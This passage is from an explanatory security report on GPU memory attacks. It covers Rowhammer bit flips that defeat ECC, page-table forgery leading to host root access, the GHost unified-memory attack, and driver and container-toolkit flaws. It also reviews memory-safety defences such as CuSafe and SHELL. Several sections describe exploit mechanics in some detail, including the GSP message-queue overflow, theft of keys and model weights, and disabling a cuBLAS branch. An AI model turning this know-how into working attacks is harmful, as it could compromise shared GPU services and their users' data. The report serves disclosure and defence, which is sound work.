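| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2.0 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 94.8 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 72,768 |

The paper's headline figure, 500 to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks, compares GPUThor on the A5000 with the others on the A6000. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor produced about 150 times as many flips as GDDRHammer and 7,000 times as many as GPUHammer. The researchers tested only one card of each of the four models, so the A5000 may have had the most flips only because that card had weak memory chips.

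The extra flips make the attack much faster. A complete attack on the page tables took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's patterns and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026). Those times are presumably for a card with ECC off, since the errors that get past ECC came hours apart.

#### Why ECC stopped being enough

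With ECC off, the researchers counted how often two or more flips landed in the same 16 bytes. Across the four cards, they found 387 double flips, which ECC would detect but could not repair, and two triple flips, which it would miss. The A5000 had 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

Double errors can occur even if the flips are scattered at random. Each bank of the A5000 contains about 4.2 million 16-byte pieces. If 23,597 flips landed at random in each bank, two would fall in the same piece about 66 times per bank, or about 265 times in four banks, which is close to the 306 that the researchers found. The number of double errors grows with the square of the number of flips, so ten times as many flips cause about a hundred times as many double errors. At GPUHammer's rate of two flips per bank, an attacker would almost never have seen one. ECC protected the A6000 in 2025 because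 flips were rare, which is no longer true with GPUThor.

The researchers then turned ECC on and hammered an A6000 in their laboratory. They could not do this with the other three cards because the cloud provider they rented them from does not let customers turn ECC on. The Hacker News reports that a day of hammering one bank caused 11 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it silently "corrected" to the wrong value. That is a detected error about every two hours, though the paper's introduction gives an average of one per hour. The researchers estimated, but did not measure, one every 20 minutes for the A5000.

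#### What a detected error does to the card

A detected error stops the GPU from continuing with bad data, but it also stops the work of everyone else sharing the card. On Ampere cards, it ends every running GPU kernel and makes the card unusable until someone resets it. On a cloud system, recovery can take up to 20 minutes. An attacker who only wants to interrupt a shared AI service can therefore do so even with ECC on.

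The damage can also be lasting. At the next reset, the card permanently retires the affected row and replaces it with a spare. After nine such errors in one bank, or 512 across the card, the spares count as used up and the card reports that it is defective and should be returned to its maker, even though its memory cells may be no weaker than before. At the rate that The Hacker News reports, an attacker would reach the nine-error limit in less than a day.

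Even when the GPU detects an error, the attacker's GPU kernel can use the altered data before the GPU stops it. Lin and colleagues found that the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running kernels after it detects an error. A double flip in a page table entry, which ECC is supposed to catch, may therefore still give the attacker access to memory they shouldn't reach.

Each time ECC corrects a single flip, the GPU adds to a counter that the operator can monitor. Single flips are far more common than double ones, so a sudden rise in the counter may mean someone is hammering. But any user of the card can read the counter with a standard NVIDIA tool, so attackers can also use it to see that their hammering is working.

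#### One card, four cards or none?

Press reports disagree about whether the researchers gained full administrator ("root") access to a host computer while ECC was on. The Next Web says they did so on all four cards. The Hacker News and CyberInsider (2026) also report that they succeeded, but The Hacker News names only the A6000. *GPUThor* (Root, 2026), an article for the security company Kaspersky, says the researchers claimed such an attack was possible but did not demonstrate it.

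Lin and colleagues list privilege escalation (gaining powers that the user was not given) with ECC on among their main results, but only for the A6000. That result contradicts Root. They could not turn on ECC on the A4000, A4500 and A5000, which rules out The Next Web's version. They showed bit flips on all four cards with ECC off. The Next Web also wrongly presents the 387 double flips as the result of tests with ECC on.

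The other three cards probably have the same weakness. They use the same type of memory and the same generation of GPU, and the A5000 had far more double flips than the A6000. But an attack would also depend on where those flips fall, and nobody has shown an attack on these cards with ECC on.

### What NVIDIA told its customers

In response to GPUHammer, NVIDIA stated in a July 2025 security notice that turning on system-level ECC mitigates the problem. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from Volta to Blackwell. The advice was accurate for GPUHammer, but there was already reason to doubt that ECC would remain effective, because researchers had defeated similar ECC in CPU memory, first on DDR3 and then on DDR4.

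The Toronto researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. At NVIDIA's request, they kept the work secret until 25 August. NVIDIA published a new notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources among researchers, summarised it for the administrators of its member sites.

According to OSG, NVIDIA still recommends ECC but now says customers should not treat it as complete protection and should combine it with the IOMMU. The IOMMU limits what an attacker can do to the host after corrupting the GPU's page tables, but it does not prevent flips. NVIDIA also advises customers to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares their GPUs, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. A new driver cannot fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

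The notice and the paper list the same four affected models, on which researchers demonstrated bit flips. OSG describes the takeover as an attack on "ECC-protected GPUs" but doesn't say that it worked on every model. NVIDIA did not assign the flaw a CVE number, the identifier companies use to track known vulnerabilities, so an operator who searches only for CVEs will miss it.

The researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026, the opening day of the conference where they were to present the paper. Operators should plan as if attackers have it. Even without the code, a skilled team could rebuild the attack from the paper's description.

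### HBM, newer GPUs and other makers

The evidence of flips on GPUs comes from GDDR6, and GPUThor's comes from a single generation of cards. Most published attempts on GPUs with other kinds of memory have failed. However, *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (Olgun et al., 2023) showed that HBM cells can flip. The experiments used HBM2 chips on FPGA boards, which are programmable hardware that researchers use for testing.

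| Memory or card | What researchers or NVIDIA reported |
|---|---|
| GDDR6 on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Flips on every card |
| GDDR6 on the A10 and RTX 2080 Ti | Not among the cards NVIDIA lists as confirmed vulnerable |
| GDDR6X | No flips on an RTX 3080 with GPUHammer, or on the devices tested with GPUThor's patterns |
| HBM2 chips on FPGA boards, outside a GPU | Flips |
| HBM2e | No flips on an A100 with GPUHammer, or on the devices tested with GPUThor's patterns |
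| GDDR7 | No flips found |
| AMD GPUs | Not tested with GPUHammer or GPUThor |

A failed attempt to flip bits in a GPU's memory is weak evidence that the memory is safe. In 2025, GPUHammer's results suggested that the A6000's memory had about 16 weak bits per gigabyte. A year later, the figure for the same model was more than 100,000. The first figure mostly reflected the limits of the attack, since the memory had not become worse.

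The same caution applies to NVIDIA's statement, reported by CyberInsider, that GPUThor's patterns caused no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested. The researchers had fitted those patterns to the TRR schedule they measured on Ampere cards with GDDR6. A chip that checks for aggressor rows at different times, or tracks more rows, could resist these patterns but still be vulnerable to others. The failed attempts on the A100 and other HBM2e devices therefore don't show that GPUs with HBM are safe. That would require either working out the memory's defences in the same detail and failing to get around them, or measuring how many activations the cells can withstand and showing that no GPU program can reach that number.

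The A100 matters most here because many companies have trained and run large models on it. The Next Web, citing another news site, says the GPUThor paper considers a takeover possible on the A100 because the card uses the same class of ECC. An attacker would first have to flip enough bits in the A100's HBM, and nobody has reported flipping any. For now, an A100 is a better choice than an A6000 for someone worried about Rowhammer because known attacks fail on it, though a new attack could succeed.

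TechSpot reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards automatically enable on-die ECC if they support it. This should make an attack harder, since the memory chip corrects single flips before they reach the rest of the GPU. But it does not guarantee protection, and Lin and colleagues point out that researchers have successfully attacked DDR5 memory in CPUs despite its on-die ECC. According to The Next Web, their paper also says that a repair feature on Blackwell would slow GPUThor but not stop it. As Root says, attacks on these newer accelerators remain unproven.

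The safety of GDDR6 cards outside the confirmed list is more doubtful than that of HBM cards, because GPU programs have already flipped bits in GDDR6. OSG's members have used two such cards that NVIDIA doesn't name, the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti, and OSG asked its members to prioritize checking shared machines with GDDR6. NVIDIA says the risk varies with the memory device, the platform and the settings, so a result from one card may not hold for another, perhaps not even one of the same model.

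There is little evidence about Rowhammer on AMD GPUs. Rowhammer is a weakness of DRAM in general, and some AMD cards, including the Radeon RX 7900 XT, use GDDR6. An attacker would have to work out AMD's address layout and how its memory controller handles repeated requests, as the Toronto researchers did for NVIDIA. GPUThor's code therefore wouldn't work unmodified on an AMD card, but this does not show how many of the card's bits would flip under a pattern made for it.

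## Can an attack on the GPU take over the host computer?

An attack on a GPU can take over the host computer. In 2026 two research teams started with an ordinary user's CUDA program, flipped a bit in the GPU's page tables and ended with a root shell, a command line with full administrator powers. One team did this with the IOMMU on, although it is meant to protect the host from its devices. An attacker can also use unified memory to get from the GPU into a host program, or exploit an ordinary bug in the GPU driver or in the software that gives containers access to the GPU, without tampering with the GPU's memory.

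### Why one flipped bit can be enough

A page table entry holds the number of a physical page, and this number counts in steps of 4 kilobytes. If Rowhammer flips bit k of the number (counting from zero), the mapping moves by

2<sup>k</sup> × 4 kilobytes

The mapping moves to a higher address if the bit flips from 0 to 1, and to a lower one otherwise. Flipping bit 12, for example, moves the mapping by 4,096 × 4 kilobytes, or 16 megabytes. For GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found nine usable flips on an RTX A6000, which moved mappings by between 16 megabytes and 32 gigabytes.

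The attacker wants the mapping to point to another of their own page tables. If it does, their program can read and write that table like ordinary data. They can then reach any page on the card by writing its page number into the table, without flipping another bit. They can also change the two-bit field that marks whether a page is in GPU or host memory, which makes the GPU treat the page number as a host address.

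The way the driver allocates memory makes this difficult. Rowhammer only works if the attacker's rows are close to the page table, but the driver puts page tables in 2-megabyte regions some distance from user data. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) measured a starting gap of about 270 megabytes on an A6000. Once the first region is full, however, the driver takes the next one from the same part of memory as user data.

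An ordinary 2-megabyte page needs only a 16-byte entry, so filling a 2-megabyte region with entries would normally take 256 gigabytes of data, more than five times what the card holds. Hu and colleagues mapped the same physical memory at many virtual addresses, which creates entries without using more memory. Lin and colleagues made the driver use smaller pages, which need more entries, and filled a region with 1 gigabyte of data.

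Lin and colleagues also had to detect when the driver created a new region, because the driver doesn't notify user programs. They kept the GPU's memory almost full, so that each new region forced the driver to move a page of data to the host. The attacker's program can measure the delay this causes.

Most flips are still useless for this purpose. The flip has to hit a bit that moves the mapping far enough, and the attacker's rows must lie outside the region that holds the page table. Hu and colleagues could use 9.2% of the flips they found, and Lin and colleagues could use 9 out of 34 (26%).

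### GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach

Three teams worked on page-table attacks independently and presented them at the same security conference in May 2026.

| Attack | What it corrupts | Card | ECC | IOMMU | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | An entry in the last-level page table | RTX A6000 | Off | Not stated in the paper | Read and write access to GPU and host memory |
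| GeForge | An entry one level higher, in the page directory | RTX 3060 | Off | Off | Read and write access to GPU and host memory, and a root shell |
| GPUBreach | An entry in the last-level page table | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Read and write access to GPU memory, and a root shell |

An entry in the page directory points to a whole page table. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues flipped a bit in such an entry on the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, so that it pointed to a forged page table. This gave them control of every entry in that table at once. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060. The card is not among the four models that NVIDIA listed as affected in August 2026, so other GDDR6 cards missing from that list may also be vulnerable.

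#### How much host memory GDDRHammer reaches

Sources differ on whether GDDRHammer needs the IOMMU to be off. Hu and colleagues report that GDDRHammer let them read and write all of the host's memory after an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials. Neither their description of the attacker nor their list of equipment mentions the IOMMU. *GPU Memory Exploits*, the joint website of the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, lists "IOMMU disabled" as a condition for GeForge but lists no condition for GDDRHammer. Schneier writes that both attacks need it off.

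Schneier's version fits how the hardware works, because a GPU can reach all of host memory only if the IOMMU is off or set not to restrict the card. The paper therefore doesn't show that GDDRHammer can bypass a working IOMMU.

The test also did not demonstrate a takeover. A victim program stored a secret in host memory and printed the secret's address, and the attacker's program then changed the secret. The paper reports no root shell, though someone who can write anywhere in host memory could obtain one.

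#### Default settings

These conditions are common. According to Schneier, the IOMMU is off in default BIOS settings, although NVIDIA and AMD recommend turning it on. ECC is off by default on GDDR6 cards because it takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rent out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off.

ECC would have stopped all three attacks as published, but Lin and colleagues later used GPUThor to tamper with an A6000's page tables while ECC was on.

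### How GPUBreach gets past the IOMMU

Even with the IOMMU on, the GPU can access the regions of host memory that the driver has opened to it. Some of these regions hold messages from the GPU to the driver, including notifications from the GSP, the small processor that manages the card, and reports of failed memory accesses from the GPU's MMU. User programs normally cannot write to these regions, and NVIDIA wrote the driver assuming that their contents are genuine.

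An attacker's GPU kernel can use forged page table entries to overwrite a message before the driver reads it. Lin and colleagues inspected the driver's code by hand and found dozens of places where it uses unchecked data from the GPU. The driver uses some of these values as the length of a copy, the limit of a loop or a position in an array. In some places NVIDIA's developers had written a check, but only for debugging, and the compiler leaves it out of the released driver.

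The main exploit uses the GSP's message queue. A long message occupies several slots, and the first one records how many. The driver copies the message into a buffer with room for 16 slots but doesn't check that the number is 16 or less. If the attacker raises the number above 16, the copy runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites pointers stored next to it. The driver later writes a four-byte value through one of those pointers. The attacker chooses both the destination and the value, and uses them to change the record of which user owns their process, so that the operating system treats the process as root's.

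This is an ordinary buffer overflow, but it happens in privileged code on the host. The IOMMU worked as designed, since the GPU wrote only to memory that the driver had opened to it. The flaw is in how the driver handles the data in that memory.

The attacker must also know where the operating-system kernel's data are in memory, which ASLR normally hides. Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already learned this through a separate side channel. The operating system keeps running, but the attack corrupts the message queue, so the GPU stops working until someone resets it, which an administrator might notice.

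#### Which machines are exposed

The driver flaw does not depend on the model of the GPU. Lin and colleagues found it in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. They also repeated the host part of the attack on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4, an Ada Lovelace data-centre card. They had not observed any bit flips on those two cards, so they simulated the flips. The simulations show that the driver is vulnerable on these machines if an attacker can forge the GPU's page tables, but not that an attacker can forge them. The conference's reviewers similarly noted that the team had carried out the complete attack on only one GPU.

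The attack also requires managed memory, which is available on every NVIDIA GPU since Pascal, including when users share a card through MPS. Managed memory is not available when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, so this version of the attack would fail there. Lin and colleagues list the effects of MIG and confidential computing as unknown.

University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* states that the entire compromise takes under 20 seconds. In Lin and colleagues' paper, that time covers only the steps that give the attacker control of the GPU's memory. The attacker must first find usable bit flips, which differ from card to card. The researchers searched six memory banks for about three and a half hours each, or 21 hours in all. This search is a small obstacle for someone with an account on a laboratory workstation, but a larger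 one for someone who rents a cloud GPU by the hour and may get a different card next time.

Saileshwar, one of the researchers, also warns in the university article that a downloaded game or AI model could be the entry point. For a model, the download would have to include code that runs on the GPU. An attacker can't use a file that holds only weights to hammer memory unless the program that loads it has a bug.

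The team reported the attack to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid the team a $600 reward. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. The university's account, first published in June 2026, doesn't mention a driver fix.

### Keys, weights and a single instruction

An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables may not need to take over the host, because they can already reach everything other users keep on the card. Lin and colleagues tested three ways to use this access. The conference's reviewers thought the tests of stealing keys and damaging models added little, because anyone who can read and write all of the GPU's memory can obviously do both. The tests are still useful because they show how long each attack takes and how often it succeeds.

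#### Stealing encryption keys

The victim used cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A secret key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and copying the whole memory takes more than ten seconds, so the attacker had to know where and when to look.

To narrow down the location, they filled the free memory with a recognisable value and let the victim run. The system set the victim's memory to zero after use, so the pages it had used stood out, leaving about 100 candidates. They then watched the amount of free memory, which any program can check, and read the candidates as soon as it changed. Reading 2 megabytes took 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds.

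The attack recovered the complete private key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. An attacker would probably fail to get one particular key, but would recover many from a program that carries out thousands of exchanges.

#### Reading a language model's weights

A model's weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the server runs, so an attacker can copy them at any time during that period. Lin and colleagues copied about 16 gigabytes of weights in roughly a minute and a half. They then spent another 15 minutes trying to identify the model from simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros.

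They tested 11 models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families. Every model matched its own family best, including those that other developers had trained further. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correct family scored at least 0.97. But the margin was sometimes small, as the Mistral models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2.

The researchers did not turn the copied memory back into a working model. An attacker who copied a private model this way would already have its weights, but would still have to work out which numbers belong to which layer. That would be harder if the model had an unfamiliar design.

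#### Changing one instruction

Lin and colleagues also sabotaged a model without changing its weights. They targeted cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that performs matrix multiplication for PyTorch and many other programs. Its machine code is stored in GPU memory and contains thousands of branches, which are instructions that can make a thread jump to another part of the code. The researchers replaced one branch with an instruction that does nothing.

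The researchers first tried branches at random for 24 hours and found none that damaged every model. They then disabled whole pages of code, and later individual GPU kernels, to see which ones the model needed. This search took less than two hours and narrowed 5,436 branches down to 25. An attacker can run it in advance on their own machine if they know which versions of PyTorch and cuBLAS the victim uses.

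| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.1% | 6.6% shorter |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.1% | 2.9% shorter |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.1% | 4.3% shorter |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.1% | 6.6% shorter |
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.1% | 1.3% longer |

The paper's summary rounds these results to a fall from 80% to 0%. The altered models did no better than random guessing. All five are image classifiers, and the researchers did not test a language model.

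The university article calls the sabotage "all but undetectable", which is true of the change to the code but not of its effect. Checking the weights would reveal nothing wrong, and users normally cannot inspect the library's code on the GPU. An operator would easily notice a model answering at random, but would have difficulty finding the cause. Reloading the weights would not help, because the altered code would still be in memory. The operator would have to restart the program to load a fresh copy of the library.

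### Unified memory and the GHost attack

An attacker can reach host memory without forging page tables if the driver already gives GPU programs access to it. With managed memory, the programmer marks the data that both the CPU and the GPU may use. Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM), a newer Linux feature, lets a GPU kernel use any address in the host process that launched it, without any marking.

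This works through page faults. When a GPU kernel uses a host address that has no mapping on the GPU, the GPU stops the access and alerts the driver. The driver moves the surrounding 64-kilobyte block to GPU memory, updates the page table and lets the kernel continue. The driver checks that the host process has memory at that address, but not whether the programmer meant the GPU to use it.

NVIDIA has turned HMM on by default since version 535 of its open-source driver, with CUDA 12.2 or later and a recent Linux kernel, so it is active even for programs whose developers don't know about it. Roh, Choi and colleagues showed in *GHost in the Shell* that HMM lets an attacker who controls a GPU kernel take control of the host process.

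The attacker first has to learn the layout of the host process, which ASLR hides. But NVIDIA's CUDA library always maps a region it uses to communicate with the driver at the same address. That region contains a pointer to the process's heap, and the heap contains a list of where everything else is. A GPU kernel can read the pointer and then the list to find the layout without guessing.

The attacker then redirects the host program's execution. While a GPU kernel runs, the host program often waits inside a CUDA library function whose return address is on the host's stack. The kernel overwrites that address, and when the function returns, the host jumps to code the attacker chose. Alternatively, the kernel can change a table of function addresses that the library leaves writable. W^X on the CPU doesn't stop either method, because both reuse code already in the process.

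#### The tests on PyTorch and Chrome

Roh and colleagues tested the attack on an RTX 4060 with driver version 570. In PyTorch, they added a GPU kernel that copied a request into a 16-byte buffer without checking its length. A long request overwrote a function pointer, so the GPU ran the attacker's code, which made the host process run system commands.

As in the attack on model weights by Guo and colleagues, the researchers had planted the bug themselves. HMM increases the damage such a bug could do. An attacker who controls a GPU kernel can already reach what the program keeps on the GPU, but HMM also lets them reach other customers' prompts in host memory and keep control after the GPU kernel has finished.

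The Chrome test was further from a real attack. Websites can run small graphics programs on a visitor's GPU through an interface called WebGPU, but they cannot currently run CUDA code, which this attack needs. Roh and colleagues therefore built their GPU kernel into Chrome themselves, assuming that future browsers will accept such code from websites. The kernel took control of Chrome's graphics process.

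GHost gives the attacker the powers of one host process, which is less than root access. The Chrome test suggests how an attacker might gain more access. Chrome restricts its graphics process but must let it send commands to the GPU driver. The researchers were able to send the driver any command, so a bug in the driver could have let them take over the rest of the machine.

#### SHELL

Roh and colleagues also propose a defence, SHELL, that limits the GPU to data the host meant to share. A host program must pass the address of any shared data when it launches a GPU kernel, so SHELL uses a modified compiler to trace each address back to where the program allocated the memory. The program then registers that memory with the driver. When a GPU kernel tries to access any other host address, the modified driver does not move the block.

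The driver moves memory in blocks of 64 kilobytes, so private data could still reach the GPU if it is in the same block as shared data. SHELL therefore puts shared data in separate blocks. It also moves shared variables off the stack, because sharing them there would expose the return addresses beside them.

SHELL stopped both attacks from reaching private host data. The researchers measured its cost on an NVIDIA program that processes climate data:

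| Measurement | Without SHELL | With SHELL | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 3.109 seconds | 3.140 seconds | 1% |
| Reserving a shared region | 5.5 microseconds | 6.1 microseconds | 11% |
| Handling one page fault | 97 microseconds | 109 microseconds | 12% |

The program reserved a region directly only three times, so the extra time per reservation hardly mattered. A program that constantly moved data between host and GPU would have more page faults and might slow down more. Roh and colleagues tested only this one complete program because few programs use HMM yet.

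SHELL does not protect the GPU's own memory, so an attacker who exploits a bug in a GPU kernel can still run code on the GPU and change the model's weights. SHELL also requires developers to recompile their host programs and operators to install a modified driver.

A simpler option is to turn HMM off and use managed memory, though this means more work for programmers. Moving the CUDA library's fixed region to a random address would help less, because programs that use HMM pass host addresses to their GPU kernels anyway, and an attacker could start from one of those. Roh and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025.

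### Flaws in drivers and container tools

The page-table and HMM attacks are laboratory demonstrations. Real-world attackers have used a more direct method, exploiting bugs in GPU drivers. A driver is a large program that runs with operating-system kernel privileges and must accept requests from every program that uses the GPU. If a malformed request triggers a memory error in the driver, an ordinary program can gain control of the machine without flipping a bit or running anything unusual on the GPU.

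The documented cases are on phones. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which flaws in the drivers for Arm's Mali and Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs let an ordinary app corrupt the operating-system kernel's memory. In October 2023 Arm warned of signs that attackers were exploiting a flaw in its Mali driver, CVE-2023-4211, in limited, targeted attacks. Qualcomm gave a similar warning in June 2025 about three flaws in its Adreno graphics software, based on information from Google's threat analysts. Phone GPU drivers are attractive targets because almost any app can reach them, even one the phone otherwise isolates from the rest of the system.

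NVIDIA's Linux driver has had comparable bugs. In 2025 the security company Quarkslab described two in the open-source version and used them to read and write the operating-system kernel's memory from an unprivileged program. The attacker needs an account on the machine or control of a program that already uses the GPU, and GHost could provide that control.

Many AI services run each customer's software in a container, a package that includes a program and the files it needs. Containers on one machine share its operating-system kernel, which isolates them from each other. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to the driver and libraries they need to use an NVIDIA GPU. Part of the toolkit runs on the host with root privileges each time a container starts.

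In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in this step, CVE-2025-23266, found by the security company Wiz. The privileged program accepted settings from the container it was about to start. A malicious container could use one of those settings to make the program load a library from the container's files. The library then ran as root on the host. A three-line file was enough to define such a container.

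This flaw was especially serious for clouds that let customers supply their own containers, because one customer could take over a shared machine and access everyone else's data and models. NVIDIA rated its severity 9.0 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. ECC, the IOMMU and separate page tables would not have stopped the attack, because it did not involve the GPU's memory.

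## How can GPU programs be made memory-safe?

Developers can make GPU programs much safer on existing cards by adding bounds checks to CUDA code or by writing GPU kernels in a memory-safe language. One 2026 tool adds these checks and slows programs by 13% on average. Hardware designs could provide similar protection with slowdowns of 0.2% to 8%, but researchers have only simulated them.

These defences protect a program against malicious input, such as the oversized request that Guo and colleagues used to overwrite a model's weights. They do not stop a co-tenant, who runs their own GPU code and can leave out the checks, or Rowhammer, which needs no out-of-bounds access.

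### How a bounds check works

A bounds check tests whether the address a thread is about to use lies between the start and end of the intended buffer. The GPU's MMU makes a much coarser check. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking*, using two 64-byte buffers that started 512 bytes apart. A write just past the end of the first buffer landed in the unused gap and did no harm. A write 512 bytes from the first buffer's start reached the second buffer without causing an error. The GPU stopped the program only when a write landed 2 megabytes away.

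A finer check needs the limits of each buffer, and designers have put them in different places.

| Where the limits are | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In registers, next to the pointer (a "fat pointer") | No memory lookup | Uses scarce registers |
| In the pointer's spare upper bits | No memory lookup or extra registers | Only a few bits are free |
| In memory, beside the buffer | Takes little space | Needs an extra read, and the limits can go out of date |
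| In a separate table | Has room for exact limits | Needs a lookup, and some tables take a lot of memory |

A pointer has 64 bits, but on systems where the GPU shares an address range with a modern CPU, an address can take up 57 of them. That leaves seven bits, too few to store a start address and a size.

Bounds checks slow a GPU program down because they need extra comparisons and registers, and fetching the bounds from memory slows it further. If all 32 threads of a warp had to fetch bounds before fetching their data, the checks would take memory bandwidth from the program, and that bandwidth often limits its speed.

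However, most programs need only a few sets of limits at a time. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 GPU kernels from real applications. On average, only 6% of their instructions accessed global memory, and no kernel used more than seven buffers at once. A small cache on each SM can therefore hold the limits a kernel needs.

### A pointer that carries its buffer's size

Lee, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Let-Me-In*, propose storing a buffer's size in the top five bits of every pointer to it. Five bits can't hold a size in bytes, so the allocator rounds each buffer up to a power of two, and the pointer holds a code for that power. For a buffer of S bytes, where S is at least 256, the code is

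⌈log<sub>2</sub> S⌉ − 7

The brackets mean rounding up. A 256-byte buffer has code 1, and a 1,000-byte buffer takes up 1,024 bytes and has code 3. The largest code, 31, stands for 256 gigabytes, and code 0 marks a pointer as invalid.

The allocator also starts each buffer at a multiple of the buffer's size. For example, a 256-byte buffer might start at hexadecimal address 12345600 and end at 123456FF. Moving a pointer within that buffer can change only the last two digits.

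| Operation | Resulting address | Leading digits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12345678 | 123456 | Valid, with size code 1 |
| Add 135 to the start | 123456FF | 123456 | Valid, at the buffer's last byte |
| Add 136 to the start | 12345700 | 123457 | Outside the buffer, so the code becomes 0 |

The hardware compares the old and new pointers, ignoring the lowest eight bits. If any other bit has changed, the pointer has left its buffer. The check needs no memory access because the size code determines which bits to ignore.

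The GPU does not stop the program at that point, because a C++ loop often moves a pointer one step past the end of a buffer and never uses the pointer there. The GPU raises an error only if the program then reads or writes through a pointer with code 0.

In simulation, Let-Me-In slowed programs by 0.22% on average, but rounding buffer sizes up to powers of two increased memory use by 18.7%. Two benchmark programs needed 86% and 93% more memory because their buffers were slightly larger than a power of two. AI programs could waste a lot of memory this way, since a 17-gigabyte buffer would take up 32 gigabytes.

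Let-Me-In also misses some uses of freed memory. When a program frees a buffer, the compiler's added code clears the size code in the pointer passed to the free function, but copies of that pointer still look valid. The design also restricts storing pointers in memory and rejects code that turns integers into pointers.

### Software tools for existing cards

Memcheck, the memory checker in NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, adds code to a compiled program to check whether each address the program accesses belongs to any buffer in use, but not whether that is the right buffer. NVIDIA's *Better Bug Detection* demonstrates the problem with a 512-element array and a GPU kernel that accesses one element past the end. Memcheck reported the error when the array was the only buffer, but reported nothing when the program placed a second buffer directly after it.

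CUDA 13.1 added a compiler option that catches this error by using fat pointers, which store an array's limits along with an address. Pointer arithmetic changes the address but not the limits, so the program checks each access against the original array. NVIDIA intends the option only for debugging because the extra registers it uses can prevent a GPU kernel from launching. The option also doesn't support HMM, the feature that the GHost attack on host memory exploits. Roh and colleagues proposed SHELL as a defense against that attack.

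Standard memcheck is too slow for a live service. Lee, Chung and colleagues found that it slows programs by a factor of about 33 on average. NVIDIA reports that the compiler option cuts the overhead nearly tenfold in some cases.

cuCatch, a 2023 research tool from NVIDIA, also uses fat pointers. It looks up a buffer's limits once, near the start of a function, and passes them on to every pointer derived from the original. Its table needs four bytes for every 32 bytes of data, or 12.5% more memory. cuCatch's original evaluation found a slowdown of 19%, but Ibn Ziad and colleagues, who also built cuCatch, later measured 36% on the GPU kernels they used to test GPUArmor.

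*CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs much less memory. It combines a tag in the pointer with limits stored beside the buffer. Those limits can become misleading after the program frees the buffer, because other data may overwrite them. CuSafe reduces this risk by randomising addresses and tracking when each part of the stack is in use.

CuSafe slowed 44 programs, including the language models LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, by an average of 13% and used 0.3% more memory. According to its project page, the tool is open source and has been demonstrated on an RTX 5090, a Blackwell card.

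| Tool | What it catches | What it misses | Average slowdown | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memcheck, standard mode | Accesses outside every buffer in use | Overflows into a neighbouring buffer | About 33 times | Small record for each buffer |
| cuCatch | Overflows between buffers and most uses of freed memory | Overflows within one structure, and memory that GPU kernels allocate themselves | 19–36% | 12.5% |
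| CuSafe | Out-of-bounds accesses, uses of freed memory and double frees | None of the errors in its developers' tests | 13% | 0.3% |

All three run on GPUs people can buy. But a tool that checks a program as it runs finds only the errors triggered by the program's inputs, so developers also need varied test inputs. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* reports that an NVIDIA fuzzer found 43 previously unknown bugs in 14 CUDA programs, including 19 bugs in commercial libraries. This cuFuzz is a different tool from the CuFuzz of Singh and colleagues.

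#### A common test

The table's results come from different sets of bugs. NVIDIA tested cuCatch on 56 programs that it has not released, and Lu and colleagues tested CuSafe on 33. Singh and colleagues built GMSBench, a set of 149 small programs that would allow a direct comparison, but they have used it to score only the tools in Compute Sanitizer.

| Tool | Type of error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
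| Memcheck | Out-of-bounds accesses and misuse of freed memory | 18 of 144 |
| Memcheck with CUDA error reports turned on | Freeing memory incorrectly or twice | 10 of 11 |
| Initcheck | Reading memory before writing to it | 4 of 4 |
| Racecheck | Threads changing the same data without coordination | 2 of 5 |

Memcheck caught a use of freed memory if it happened immediately after the memory was freed, but missed it once another buffer occupied the same address. It also missed all 12 cases in which a pointer to one memory space reached another. Racecheck found both errors in shared memory but none of the three in global memory.

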